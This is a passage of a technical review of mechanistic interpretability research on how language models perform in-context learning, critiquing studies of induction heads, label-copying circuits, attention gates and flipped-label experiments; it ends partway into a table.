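To find out where the model represents a whole text, Cho and colleagues compared its activations with the output of BGE M3, a separate model that turns a text into a single vector. Their measure, kernel alignment, checks whether two sets of vectors agree about which texts are similar. For text i, let $N_i$ be the 64 texts, out of 512, whose vectors are most similar to its own. The alignment is the fraction of these neighbours that the two models share:

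$$\mathrm{KA}_i=\frac{\left|N_i^{\text{language model}}\cap N_i^{\text{BGE}}\right|}{64}$$

Two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 64/512, or 0.125. If 16 of the 64 neighbours match, the score is 0.25. The two models can have different numbers of dimensions, because the measure compares only lists of neighbours.

Alignment was higher at the forerunner token than at the last token of the text or at the label token. In Llama 3 70B it rose over roughly the first 28 layers and then stayed high. The score at the label token is harder to interpret because it is above chance before any attention is applied. At that stage every "positive" token has the same vector, so positive texts count as each other's neighbours, and BGE M3 also tends to group them. Cho and colleagues present the result as a correction to Wang and colleagues, who had described the label words as where information from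 the demonstrations collects.

Agreement with BGE M3 shows that the forerunner token carries the general meaning of a text, but not that it carries the information the task needs. To test this, Cho and colleagues trained their centroid classifier on the forerunner states of 256 labelled texts. It classified 84% of test items correctly in layer 34 of Llama 3 70B, compared with 66% for the model's own answers. The comparison favours the classifier, which had 256 labelled examples against the model's four. Still, the result shows that the classes are far enough apart for a simple comparison of vectors to separate them. However, the heads that Cho and colleagues hold responsible for retrieval are most common in layer 31, so some of this information may come from copied labels by layer 34.

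Alignment also rose with the number of demonstrations before the text. Without demonstrations, the model encoded texts less well when it predicted their wording poorly, but this disadvantage disappeared with eight demonstrations. Demonstrations can therefore improve an answer without label copying, by helping the model encode the query.

A text's encoding also depends on its position. The conference poster by Cho and colleagues gives similarities between forerunner states in layer 24 on SST-2, on a scale where identical directions score 1. Encodings of the same text after eight and twelve demonstrations scored 0.93, but those after one and twelve scored only 0.62. Two different texts, each after twelve demonstrations, scored 0.83. Similarity in the full residual stream can therefore depend more on position than on the text, just as topic outweighed sentiment in the earlier example with two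 coordinates. A head that compared every direction would tend to favour the nearest demonstrations.

The model doesn't need the colon in particular. Accuracy on SST-2 was 91.6% with the normal format and 91.4% with "@" in place of the colon, though it fell to 78.9% with "hello". When Cho and colleagues removed the colons, the line breaks and the words "sentence" and "sentiment" together, accuracy fell to chance (51.0%). They suggest that the model needs separators to divide the prompt into texts, and in layer 2 more than half of the heads attended mainly to such tokens. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the forerunner token, because removing all the formatting also removes the markers that divide the prompt.

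### Merging the text with its label

For the second step, Cho and colleagues measured alignment between the forerunner token in one layer and the label token in the next. They replaced the ordinary labels with "A", "B" and "C", which removes most of the effect of label meaning. Alignment rose gradually, then jumped once the encoding at the forerunner token was complete, as expected if the encoding moves from the forerunner token to the label token.

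They also counted the heads that could move it. Cho and colleagues counted a head as a forerunner token head if the label token gave its forerunner an attention weight of at least 5/n, where n is the number of tokens before the label. This is about five times the weight that uniform attention would give. The counts were almost the same whether the label in the prompt was right or wrong. Attention to the preceding token was also about as strong at ordinary positions as at label tokens. The merge therefore seems to be a general tendency to copy from the previous token, which happens to suit the prompt format.

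To check what information reaches label tokens, they applied the centroid classifier trained on forerunner states to those tokens. In the layers where copying takes place, it identified the class of the text with high accuracy, even when the label was wrong. A second classifier, trained on label tokens, identified the label itself. After layer 35, the class of the text became harder to decode from the label token. A label token thus holds both the content of its demonstration and its own identity in a form that linear methods can separate, as the first of the four claims requires. However, these probes don't show that later heads use the content.

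### Finding the right labels

Cho and colleagues defined the heads of the third step by their attention from the query position. Suppose the prompt has k demonstrations, n tokens and a task with c possible labels. The two criteria are

$$\text{induction head: } \sum_{\text{all labels}} a_j>\frac{5k}{n}\qquad\quad \text{correct induction head: } \sum_{\text{correct labels}} a_j>\frac{5k}{c\,n}$$

where the correct labels are the label tokens that match the query's true label. The first threshold is again five times what equal attention would give. The second divides it by the number of possible labels. They applied both criteria to each prompt and counted how often each head passed.

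In Llama 3 70B, fewer than half of the induction heads were correct ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that only a minority of heads compare texts in a way that suits the task. But a head can meet the second criterion without preferring the correct label. For example, in an SST-2 prompt with 100 tokens and two demonstrations of each class, the thresholds are 0.20 for all labels and 0.10 for the correct ones. The three heads in this table are invented.

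| Attention to correct labels | Attention to wrong labels | Induction head | Correct induction head | Share on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.11 | yes | yes | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | no | yes | 92% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | yes | no | 14% |

The head in the top row divides its attention equally and still counts as correct. The head below it nearly always picks the right label but isn't an induction head by the first criterion. If the correct label is missing from the prompt, no head can meet the second criterion, however well it compares texts. The finding that most induction heads are not correct therefore reflects both poor matching and prompts that lack the correct label.

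A second measurement avoids the thresholds. It takes the attention that goes to correct labels and divides it by the attention that goes to all labels, as in the last column of the table. Cho and colleagues computed this share in three ways for each layer:

- from the dot products of the full residual-stream vectors, without any head's query-key matrix;
- as an average over all the heads in the layer;
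- from the best head in the layer.

The best heads selected the right labels well, but the full vectors and the average over heads selected them poorly. Cho and colleagues infer that the residual stream contains enough information for the task but also much that interferes, and that a head succeeds by comparing only the relevant part. A head's query-key matrix determines which part it compares, and they call this part an induction subspace.

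The poor result for full vectors is weaker evidence than it looks. Cho and colleagues used softmax to turn the heads' scores into weights, but for the full vectors they divided each score by the total. If the correct label scores 11 and the wrong one 10, softmax gives the correct label 73% of the weight, while division gives it 52%. This difference in method could explain part of the gap between the full vectors and the best heads. The heads also use trained matrices, which the full-vector comparison lacks. A trained comparison that used every dimension might do as well as the best head.

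The average may also be low because it gives every head the same weight, including the many heads that barely attend to labels. Those heads add little to the output, so their poor selection may do little harm.

### Why the best head is weak evidence

The result for the best head has a more serious problem, because Cho and colleagues chose that head separately for every prompt. They computed the share of attention on correct labels for each of the 64 heads in a layer and kept the highest value, which requires knowing the right answer. If no head compared texts and each head's share were a random number between 0 and 1, the highest of the 64 would still average 0.98. A high value therefore doesn't show that any head consistently selects the right label, and the model has no way to identify the best head for a given prompt.

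Their result for one head is more convincing. On SST-2, head 32 in layer 31 had a correct rate of 0.95, while head 9 in the same layer had a rate of 0.00. When Cho and colleagues plotted the label tokens as transformed by each head's query-key matrix, the two classes were easier to separate in head 32 than in head 9. Head 32's high rate can't come from picking a different head for each prompt, since the same head was correct on 95% of them. However, it is still the best of 64 heads in a layer they chose for having many correct heads, and they don't report testing it on separate prompts from those used to choose it.

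Even a reliable head might not affect the answer. Testing this would require patching the query's vector within a subspace fixed in advance, with a random subspace of the same size as a control. Cho and colleagues did not run this test, so their measurements show where a useful comparison is available but not whether the model depends on it.

The third claim, that matching needs only a few directions, remains untested, because an induction subspace as defined in the paper can have as many dimensions as the attention head, which has 128 in Llama 3 70B.

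### Do different tasks use different subspaces?

To compare tasks, Cho and colleagues counted how many times each head h met the criterion for a correct induction head on each dataset. Writing $n_1(h)$ and $n_2(h)$ for the counts on two datasets, they defined the overlap as

$$S=\frac{2\sum_h \min\left(n_1(h),\,n_2(h)\right)}{\sum_h \left(n_1(h)+n_2(h)\right)}$$

The overlap is 1 if every head has the same count on both datasets and 0 if no head appears on both. In Llama 3 70B, the overlaps ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. Cho and colleagues interpret the shared heads as ones that work for many tasks, and the rest as ones that the model uses for particular tasks. Since each head has its own query-key matrix, they infer that some of the subspaces are task-specific. This would explain how the model in the two-coordinate example can classify by sentiment in one prompt and by topic in another, even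 though its weights are fixed.

The overlaps don't fit that reading very well. SST-5 requires nearly the same judgement as SST-2, so its correct heads should resemble those for SST-2 more than those for TREC, which involves classifying questions by type. In all four models, the correct heads for SST-5 resemble those for TREC more, as these values from Cho and colleagues show.

| Datasets compared | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 40B | Falcon 7B |
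|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and MR (two labels each) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SST-2 and SST-5 (two and five labels) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| SST-5 and TREC (five and six labels) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The number of labels seems to matter at least as much as the subject of the task. The definition of a correct induction head uses a threshold that falls as the number of labels rises, and the number of labels also affects how often the correct label is missing from the prompt. Heads may still specialise by task, but a test would have to compare tasks with the same number of labels and with the correct label always in the prompt.

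### Cutting the links

To test whether the three steps affect the answer, Cho and colleagues set the attention weights for one kind of link to zero and measured accuracy again. They started with the first quarter of the layers and added later layers until they had included all of them. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen links from the same layers. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over the six datasets, which was 68.55% with every link intact.

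| Link removed | First quarter of layers | First half | All layers | Control, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its forerunner token | −4.98 | −15.82 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to the query position | −13.87 | −21.10 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Forerunner token to label token | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Label token to the query position | −5.14 | −10.03 | −10.22 | −0.06 |
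| No demonstrations in the prompt | | | −17.90 | |

The link from the label tokens to the query position matters most for label copying. Cutting it in every layer lowered performance by 10.22 points, while cutting random links lowered it by 0.06. The first loss is 57% of the 17.90 points lost when the demonstrations were removed altogether. Gao and Gao found a similar share using patching, tracing 60% of the effect of a change of class through the heads that retrieve labels. Cutting random links is a weak test, because most links in a prompt join tokens that have little to do with the answer. Cutting other links into the query position would have been a stricter comparison.

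About half of the 10.22 points disappeared when the cut covered only the first eight of the model's 32 layers. Retrieval is the last of the three steps and should come after the model has encoded the texts and merged them with their labels. Early attention to the labels may instead give the query position information about which words are serving as labels in this prompt. Cho and colleagues report that the steps overlap more in Llama 3 8B than in the 70B model, which makes this hard to distinguish from early retrieval.

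The evidence for the second step is weaker. In the three-step account, a label token gets the content of its demonstration from the forerunner token, and the model then matches the query against that content. Cutting the link from forerunner to label should therefore lower performance about as much as cutting the link from label to query. The drop was 3.42 points, a third as large. One explanation is that label tokens also take content directly from the input text, as Wang and colleagues had proposed, which this cut does not block. Another is that the query can match a word like "positive" by its meaning, without any content from the demonstration. Repeating the cut with arbitrary labels would remove the second possibility.

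Blocking the first step causes the largest losses, but these are also the hardest to interpret. If the query position is cut off from the query's text, the model can't read what it has to classify, so any theory predicts a large loss. Cutting the demonstration texts off from their forerunner tokens left accuracy at about 38%, which is 13 points lower than with no demonstrations. Missing information cannot explain this, because a prompt without demonstrations lacks the same information. Cho and colleagues suggest that the forerunner tokens then look alike, and that later heads match the query's colon with the other colons and copy whatever labels follow. If so, the loss reflects the harm a confused match can do and is weak evidence of how much the model normally gains from step one.

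### Prompts without the correct label

Cho and colleagues repeated the cuts on prompts that didn't contain the correct label. Llama 3 8B answered 33.4% of them correctly, compared with 50.7% when it had no demonstrations. Cutting attention from the label tokens to the query position in all layers raised its accuracy by 22.95 points. The same cut raised Falcon 7B's accuracy by 29.26 points, from 27.4%. When the correct label is absent, this attention draws the model towards the wrong labels, which is good evidence that it carries the identity of the labels to the query position.

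This result also affects how to interpret the 10.22-point drop, because the main test included such prompts. If Cho and colleagues drew the four demonstrations at random and the classes were equally common, about a quarter of the prompts over the six datasets would lack the correct label. If those prompts gained 23 points while the average fell by 10, the others must have lost about 22. This estimate is rough because the real datasets are not balanced, but it suggests that the main result understates how much the model relies on the link when there is a correct label to copy.

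### Does the circuit dominate?

Cho and colleagues wanted to show that the circuit "dominates or at least participates" in the process, and in their summary they claim that it dominates. The cuts in Llama 3 8B establish only that it participates. A claim of dominance covers the whole circuit, but the link from forerunner to label had a weak effect, so one of the three steps has little support. Accuracy after cutting the link from label to query was also still 58.3%, almost eight points higher than without demonstrations. The two figures should have been equal if demonstrations helped only through that link.

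The test can show little in Falcon 7B, because demonstrations raised the model's accuracy by only 4.28 points, from 60.99% to 65.27%. Cutting the link from label to query lowered accuracy by 5.92 points, more than the demonstrations had added, and cutting the link from forerunner to label lowered it by 1.27. Cho and colleagues don't report these cuts for Llama 3 70B, the model they used for most of their measurements.

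They accept that the figures don't fully match their account and attribute the difference to other routes through the network. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so information can skip steps or take several paths at once. They describe three such bypass routes.

Several copies of the three-step process could run at the same time in different layers. In Llama 3 70B, the measured steps occur in a fairly clear order. They overlap more in models with fewer layers, such as Falcon 7B, which has 32 layers with 71 heads each. This is consistent with parallel circuits, but the overlap could also mean that the steps have no strict order.

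**Direct decoding.** The encoding of the query might affect the output without retrieval, which would explain how a model can classify a text with no demonstrations. Cho and colleagues applied the final matrix of Llama 3 8B to its intermediate layers on SST-2, and accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100% around layer 18. But they note that all three steps have happened by then, so the test doesn't show whether the first step affects the output directly.

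In shortcut induction, the query position would directly copy a prediction made at an earlier forerunner token. The model predicts a label at every forerunner token, including those in the demonstrations, so the forerunner token of the fourth demonstration holds a prediction based on the first three. Cutting all links between forerunner tokens reduced accuracy by 1.56 points, compared with 0.71 for the control, so this route, if it exists, contributes little on its own.

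None of these tests measures how much of the remaining eight points each route accounts for, and Cho and colleagues leave a complete list of routes to later work. Cutting several routes together would show whether they explain the difference. Without that test, the bypass routes are a reasonable explanation of the mismatch, but they also make the claim of dominance hard to refute, since any accuracy that remains after a cut can be attributed to a bypass route. On the poster, Cho and colleagues also question whether copying from context is enough to explain in-context learning, since a model can give labels that no demonstration contains.

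### Saturation, wrong labels and position

Cho and colleagues also use the three steps to explain several known features of in-context learning, but some of these explanations are much better supported than others.

Accuracy usually stops improving after a certain number of demonstrations, an effect known as saturation. Cho and colleagues plotted the label tokens of SST-2 prompts in the induction subspace of head 32, together with an estimate of which label each region would attend to. This map changed considerably with a second demonstration but hardly at all with a sixteenth. They suggest that later demonstrations tend to fall within the region that earlier ones already cover. They plotted only a few prompts, however, and didn't test whether demonstrations outside the covered region help more. Any average also changes less with its sixteenth member than with its second. Gao and Gao instead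 propose that each head has a roughly fixed amount of attention to divide among the matching labels.

Cho and colleagues use the merge in step two to explain why wrong labels often do less harm than a vote over labels would predict. On SST-2 and MR, the classifier trained on forerunner states predicted the class of a text more accurately from a correct label token than from the forerunner, and less accurately from a wrong label token. They infer that the directions for text and label meaning partly overlap, so that a correct label strengthens the encoding of its text and a wrong label weakens it. A badly labelled demonstration would then be a poorer match for any query. They add that larger models have more dimensions and therefore less overlap, which could be why wrong labels affect them more. They measured the difference in the classifier's accuracy, but they didn't measure the overlap,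 compare it between models of different sizes, or change it to see whether the model's accuracy changed.

Cho and colleagues attribute recency bias to the first step, since texts in nearby positions have similar encodings and should therefore attract more attention. They measured this similarity in the full residual stream, but didn't measure its effect on answers. By their account, the heads that matter compare only part of the residual stream, so position would bias those heads only if it also affects the directions they read. The figures don't establish that it does.

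They attribute majority-label bias to the many heads that attend to labels almost regardless of class, but they didn't remove these heads to see whether the bias went away.

The effect of the prompt's format is the only bias for which the researchers changed the supposed cause. They gave Llama 3 8B SST-2 prompts with different forerunner tokens, and applied the model's final matrix to each token's representation before the first layer to see which label it favoured. The model's final answers leaned towards the same label. This lean disappeared after calibration, which subtracts the preference the model shows when there is no query. The experiment is stronger evidence that the format is linked to the bias than that direct decoding produces it, because one of the forerunners contained the word "positive", which could favour that label in many ways.

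## A key-value memory at the label tokens

Cho and colleagues' probes show that a label token carries its own identity and the content of the text before it, but they do not show that later heads use either. Gao and Gao tested whether later heads use this information by patching activations in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all base models (not trained to follow instructions). They describe the label tokens as a key-value memory, which returns a stored value when given a matching key. The key is the class of a demonstration's text, and the value is the demonstration's label.

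If the account is right, changing a demonstration's class should act through the key vectors at the label tokens, which determine where a head attends. Changing its label should act through the value vectors there ($W_V z_j$), which determine what the head copies.

### Pairs of prompts that differ in one place

Each prompt lists demonstrations as a sentence, an arrow and a label, and ends with a query sentence and an arrow. The last arrow is the query position. Most of the labels are arbitrary, either symbols such as "foo" and "bar" or rare strings such as "quil" and "zorp". Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that match token for token except for one of these changes:

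- replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class;
- replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length, as a control;
- exchanging the two labels throughout;
- replacing the query with a sentence of the other class;
- renaming repeated labels so that no label occurs twice.

Because the positions in the two prompts line up, the researchers could patch any activation from one into the other and measure how much of the difference in margin it accounts for.

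Replacing the query can distinguish matching from a preference for the latest label, but Yu and Ananiadou did not run this test. In Qwen, replacing the query lowered the original label's margin by 1.33 nats.

Each group of heads was compared with a random group from the same layers. Each group was also tested on newly drawn prompts, to guard against the possibility that its heads were selected by chance. The new prompts used the same pools of sentences, so this test doesn't show that the heads work on other kinds of text.

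Some of the "sentence classification" tasks are much simpler than classifying real sentences. The twelve-demonstration prompt that Gao and Gao print assigns "quil" to strings of made-up words like "kludom trolom blidom" and "zorp" to strings like "tratak grodak gridak", so a head could solve it by matching word endings. They later repeated parts of the study with topics, sentiment and languages, and the same heads retrieved labels in those tasks too.

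### Labels in the values, classes in the keys

Exchanging the labels throughout a prompt lowered the original answer's margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole effect, but Gao and Gao point out that this must happen in any transformer. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and the difference can reach other positions only through the keys and values there. If those keys and values come from the exchanged prompt in every layer, the computation at every other position is the same as in that prompt.

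Patching fewer layers, or only the values, is more informative. The values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. The table compares this exchange with a change in one demonstration's class. The eight heads are those that select matching labels most sharply.

| Change to the prompt | Activations from the changed prompt | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | All | −7.18 |
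| Labels exchanged | Values of eight heads | −2.16 |
| Labels exchanged | Keys of the same heads | +0.56 |
| Class of one sentence changed | All | −2.87 |
| Class of one sentence changed | Label tokens, layers 21 to 29 | −2.35 |
| Class of one sentence changed | Keys of eight heads | −0.55 |
| Class of one sentence changed | Values of the same heads | +0.10 |

In these eight heads, the label affects the output through the values, and the class affects it through the keys. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, with an interval that includes zero, so the answer depends on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its other content.

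The evidence is weaker for the class than for the label. Gao and Gao attribute the 2.35 nats, or 82% of the effect, to the keys, but their table of effects describes that patch as keys and values together. The evidence separating keys from values therefore comes only from eight heads whose keys carry about a fifth of the effect. In Llama, changing the sentence moved the margin by only 0.23 nats. Gao and Gao again patched keys and values together, so they could locate the information in layers 7 to 20 of 28 but couldn't tell which of the two vectors carried it.

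### One direction for two classes

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen move the class from a sentence to its label token. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of the named heads did no more harm than ablating six random ones. For each task, Gao and Gao found one direction in the residual stream that separated the classes at the label tokens, regardless of which label the prompt paired with each class.

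One direction is all that two classes can need. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the average residual vectors at label tokens that follow texts of class A and class B, m their midpoint and $u=r_A-r_B$. Then

$$r_A=m+\tfrac12u,\qquad r_B=m-\tfrac12u$$

For any query, m adds the same amount to both scores, so only u can make a head favour one class. With c classes, the averages can differ along up to c − 1 directions, so two classes allow only one. Finding a single direction is therefore weak evidence that the model compresses its comparisons. The control with sentences of the same class is stronger evidence because it shows that other differences between sentences barely affect the answer.

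They also added this direction, u, on prompts the models had failed. With up to twelve demonstrations, the models didn't learn to sort items by features such as the third letter of a word, and those features were not linearly readable at the query position. On one such task, adding u at the query position and at the label tokens of the query's class raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding it at only one of these places had almost no effect. The researchers had to know which demonstrations matched, so the model hadn't learnt the rule. But the result shows that later layers can use a match once the information is present at both the query position and the label tokens.

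### How the query finds its match

Two heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen supply much of the information about the query's class. Patching their outputs from a prompt with the other query accounted for 0.53 of the 1.33 nats (40%), while patching random pairs of heads accounted for less than 0.05. Their output is nearly perpendicular to u (cosine 0.07). The query and the demonstrations therefore represent the same class in different directions, unlike in the two-coordinate example, where both used the sentiment coordinate. A head can still match the two because it has separate matrices for its query and key vectors.

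For a head h, let $\Delta k_h$ be the difference between its average key vectors for the two classes. Leaving out scaling and positional terms, the head's preference for one class over the other is

$$(W_Q^h z_q)^\top\Delta k_h=z_q^\top f_h,\qquad f_h=(W_Q^h)^\top\Delta k_h$$

So each head reads the query's class along one direction, $f_h$. The directions for the label-reading heads in layers 24 to 29 together span a matching subspace, which contains 64% of the squared length of what the two heads write, compared with 4% for a random subspace of the same size.

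The matching subspace is task-relevant in the sense used in earlier sections, but it isn't especially small. On average, a random subspace contains a share of any vector equal to the subspace's share of the dimensions. The 4% therefore implies that the matching subspace has about a hundred of the 2,560 dimensions in Qwen3-4B's residual stream. The heads may depend mainly on a few of these, but Gao and Gao don't report an effective dimension or patch the query only within the subspace.

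To test whether the effect passes through the comparison, they patched the two heads while holding the attention queries in layers 24 to 29 at their original values. This reduced the effect from 0.53 to 0.14 nats, and holding the queries through layer 35 reduced it to 0.04 nats. These results confirm that the effect passes through the comparison, but they don't show that the subspace is important, because the test fixed the whole query vector in each head. In SmolLM3 and Llama, the query's class depends on more heads, and no pair of heads has a comparable role.

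### The heads that copy the labels

In Qwen's upper layers, about ninety heads attend more from the query position to labels of the matching class than to other labels. Gao and Gao call these heads "readers". Ablating twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads changed it by 0.02 nats.

They next patched in the outputs of twenty readers at the query position from a prompt with a class changed. In each cell of this table, the first number is for rare labels such as "zorp" and the second is for symbols such as "foo".

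| Model | Effect of the whole change (nats) | Effect through twenty readers (nats) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.80 / −0.95 | −1.08 / −0.54 | 60% / 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.05 / −1.30 | −2.16 / −1.52 | 105% / 117% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.92 / −0.86 | −0.86 / −0.46 | 45% / 54% |

Shares can exceed 100% because other parts of the network may have the opposite effect. A change in a demonstration alters the answer through heads that attend to matching labels, which is direct evidence for a central part of the label-copying hypothesis. In Llama, however, about half of the effect bypasses these twenty readers. In Qwen, only about a third of what the readers write reaches the output directly, and later attention heads and MLP layers process the rest.

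Even a single reader separates the classes to some extent, so the number of readers needs explaining. Gao and Gao argue that no head writes strongly enough to determine the answer alone. The largest direct contribution in Qwen is 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. If strength were the only limit, amplifying a few readers should make up for losing the others. To test this, they ablated seventeen of the twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with rare labels, and then multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. The margin was still 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The ablated heads must therefore have supplied information that the other three lacked. Gao and Gao leave open why training distributed the reading across so many heads.

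### A softmax law and where it fails

A reader's attention to matching labels should follow from the softmax formula. Suppose there are N label tokens, n of which match the query. Let every match have the score L, every other label the score 0, and let C be the summed exponentials of the scores at all other positions. The total attention to matching labels is then

$$m=\frac{n\,e^L}{n\,e^L+(N-n)+C}$$

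Suppose N = 12, L = 2 and C = 20. With six matches, each contributes $e^2=7.39$, so their total is 44.3 and m = 44.3/(44.3 + 6 + 20) = 0.63. With two matches, m = 14.8/(14.8 + 10 + 20) = 0.33. Each additional matching demonstration raises m, but by less than the one before.

The formula is simple algebra, so the empirical question is whether L and C stay fixed for each head. Gao and Gao fitted them on twelve-demonstration prompts with two, three, four or six classes. The fit was within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is limited evidence, because two constants per head had to fit only four cases, and some of the heads gave the matching labels just a few hundredths of their attention, so almost any small prediction would have been within 0.1. Predicting attention on prompts with only one demonstration per class was a better test, with a median error of 0.07 in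 Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The law failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the researchers' preset limit of 0.07, and the formula overestimated attention in more than nine heads out of ten. In the numerical example, going from six matches among twelve labels to nine among eighteen should raise m from 0.63 to 0.70. In one real head, the share of attention on matching labels rose only from 0.18 with six matches to 0.19 with nine. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which is split among more of them as demonstrations are added. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why.

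### Repeated labels open a gate

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it finds no match. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which is called an attention sink. This lets the model avoid copying a label in ordinary text, where most arrows and colons don't end a list of demonstrations.

Gao and Gao found that Qwen seldom retrieved a label unless at least one label in the prompt had occurred twice. They compared matched prompts with and without repeated labels and found a direction, g, that separated them at the query position. The value along g was about +18 for prompts with repeated labels and about −21 for prompts without them. Ablating sixteen early heads that attend from a token to its earlier copies lowered the +18 to about zero, which removed about half of the difference. The source of the other half is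 unknown.

Adding g to a prompt with unique labels lowered the sink's score relative to matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. A drop of this size can greatly increase the attention on matching labels. For example, suppose two of four labels match with a score of 2, the other two score 0, and the sink contributes 100 to the softmax denominator. The matching labels get 14.8/(14.8 + 2 + 100), or 0.13 of the attention. Lowering the sink's score by 3 reduces its contribution to 5 and raises their share to 0.68. The gate direction can thus make the copying heads attend more to matching labels without changing which labels they match, although in Qwen it also sharpened the match slightly.

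The readers account for only part of g's effect. When g was added to prompts with unique labels and the sixteen repeat-detecting heads were ablated, the margin was 0.58 nats above normal. Removing g from the queries of twenty readers reduced this gain to 0.43 nats, so at least a quarter of the effect depended on them. When twice as much g was added, the share was about a third.

The gate is less consistent in the other models. Llama still produced a label on 67% of prompts with unique labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Adding g raised the margin in all three models. Ablating the repeat-detecting heads should close the gate and lower the margin, but in SmolLM3 it raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao acknowledge that they have linked these heads to behaviour only in Qwen.

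### Heads that work against the latest label

Yu and Ananiadou traced the recency bias to the query-key comparison. Qwen's readers also show this bias, with scores that rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. Yet changing the order of the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, even though it moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. A set of 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call brakes, largely cancels the bias. Without these heads, the model favoured whichever label came last.

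Ablating the brakes also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating a random set of heads raised it by 0.22. Correcting for recency can't explain this increase. If the latest label is right about as often as it is wrong, heads that suppressed only that label would help on some prompts and hurt on others, with little effect on the average. The brakes must therefore also suppress correct labels that other heads are copying, much as "copy suppression" heads in earlier research do.

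Training on long lists of demonstrations did not strengthen the brakes more than training on short lists. Gao and Gao had expected it to, since recency reduces accuracy more when lists are long. After 400 training steps, ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats with long lists and 1.44 nats with short ones. The readers became about three times as important in both cases. No one yet knows why pretraining produces the brakes.

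### A hand-built model and a trained one

Gao and Gao also built the circuit in two small transformers. They set the weights of one by hand, using three attention layers to write the keys, pool the repeat signal and read the labels. Removing the heads that write the keys reduced this model's margin to zero. The model also followed the softmax law exactly, but necessarily so, because its heads use the same formula. The hand-set model shows that these parts are enough to retrieve labels, but not that training would produce them.

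For the other, they trained a four-layer model with 3.4 million parameters on artificial sentences. Each sentence had three words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed with every prompt. The model learned the task abruptly, and one or two heads in the last layer read the labels. The model had no gate and answered prompts with unique labels as well as those with repeated ones.

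This suggested that a gate develops only when copying is sometimes a mistake. In a new training set, the correct answer to every prompt with unique labels was a random label from outside the demonstrations. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four had a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 nats with unique ones. Pushing activations along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt closed the gate in two runs and opened it in two, including one where it did both.

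The experiment is good evidence that penalising retrieval can produce a gate. It doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text penalises retrieval in the same way, because the researchers designed the data so that repetition was the only sign that copying would work.

OLMo-2 is a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, which allow a comparison with pretraining. Copying a repeated label appeared first, then withholding a label when none repeated, and finally matching by class. The 7-billion-parameter version could match by class after 630 billion training tokens, while the 1-billion version never could. Each checkpoint was tested on only thirty prompts, so the order is better supported than the exact timing.

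### Flipped word labels

When demonstrations use flipped labels, such as "negative" for praise and "positive" for complaint, they conflict with the labels' usual meanings. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to this conflict, using sixteen demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and to as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models. The GPT-3 models and the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override word meaning emerges with scale.

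Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't do this at all. The main evidence is an override rate of exactly zero, but the metric's definition guarantees that result. It counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so even a model that follows the demonstrations perfectly would score zero.

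The accuracies in his appendix are more useful. SST-2 has two labels, so an accuracy below 50% means that most answers followed the flipped demonstrations.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

With eight demonstrations, the Llama base model followed the flip on 62.6% of items. Its accuracy was still falling at that point, and Wei and colleagues used four times as many on two-class tasks. Krishna Kumar also began each prompt with an instruction to classify the sentiment, which may have strengthened the ordinary meaning of the labels. His results show that these models follow a flip incompletely after a few demonstrations, but they don't establish a limit for small models.

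Other evidence counts against such a limit. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. One of them, Mamba2, is a state-space model with no attention heads, so following flipped labels does not by itself show that a model copies them by attention.

### Demonstrations against word meaning

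To measure the conflict inside models, Gao and Gao gave Qwen3 models the same demonstrations with ordinary and flipped word labels. They always counted the label that fits the demonstrations as correct. If the demonstrations contribute R to the margin and word meaning contributes P, then

$$M_{\text{ordinary}}=R+P,\qquad M_{\text{flipped}}=R-P$$

Half the sum of the two margins is R, and half their difference is P. They measured both at four model sizes.

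| Model size | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | R | P | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
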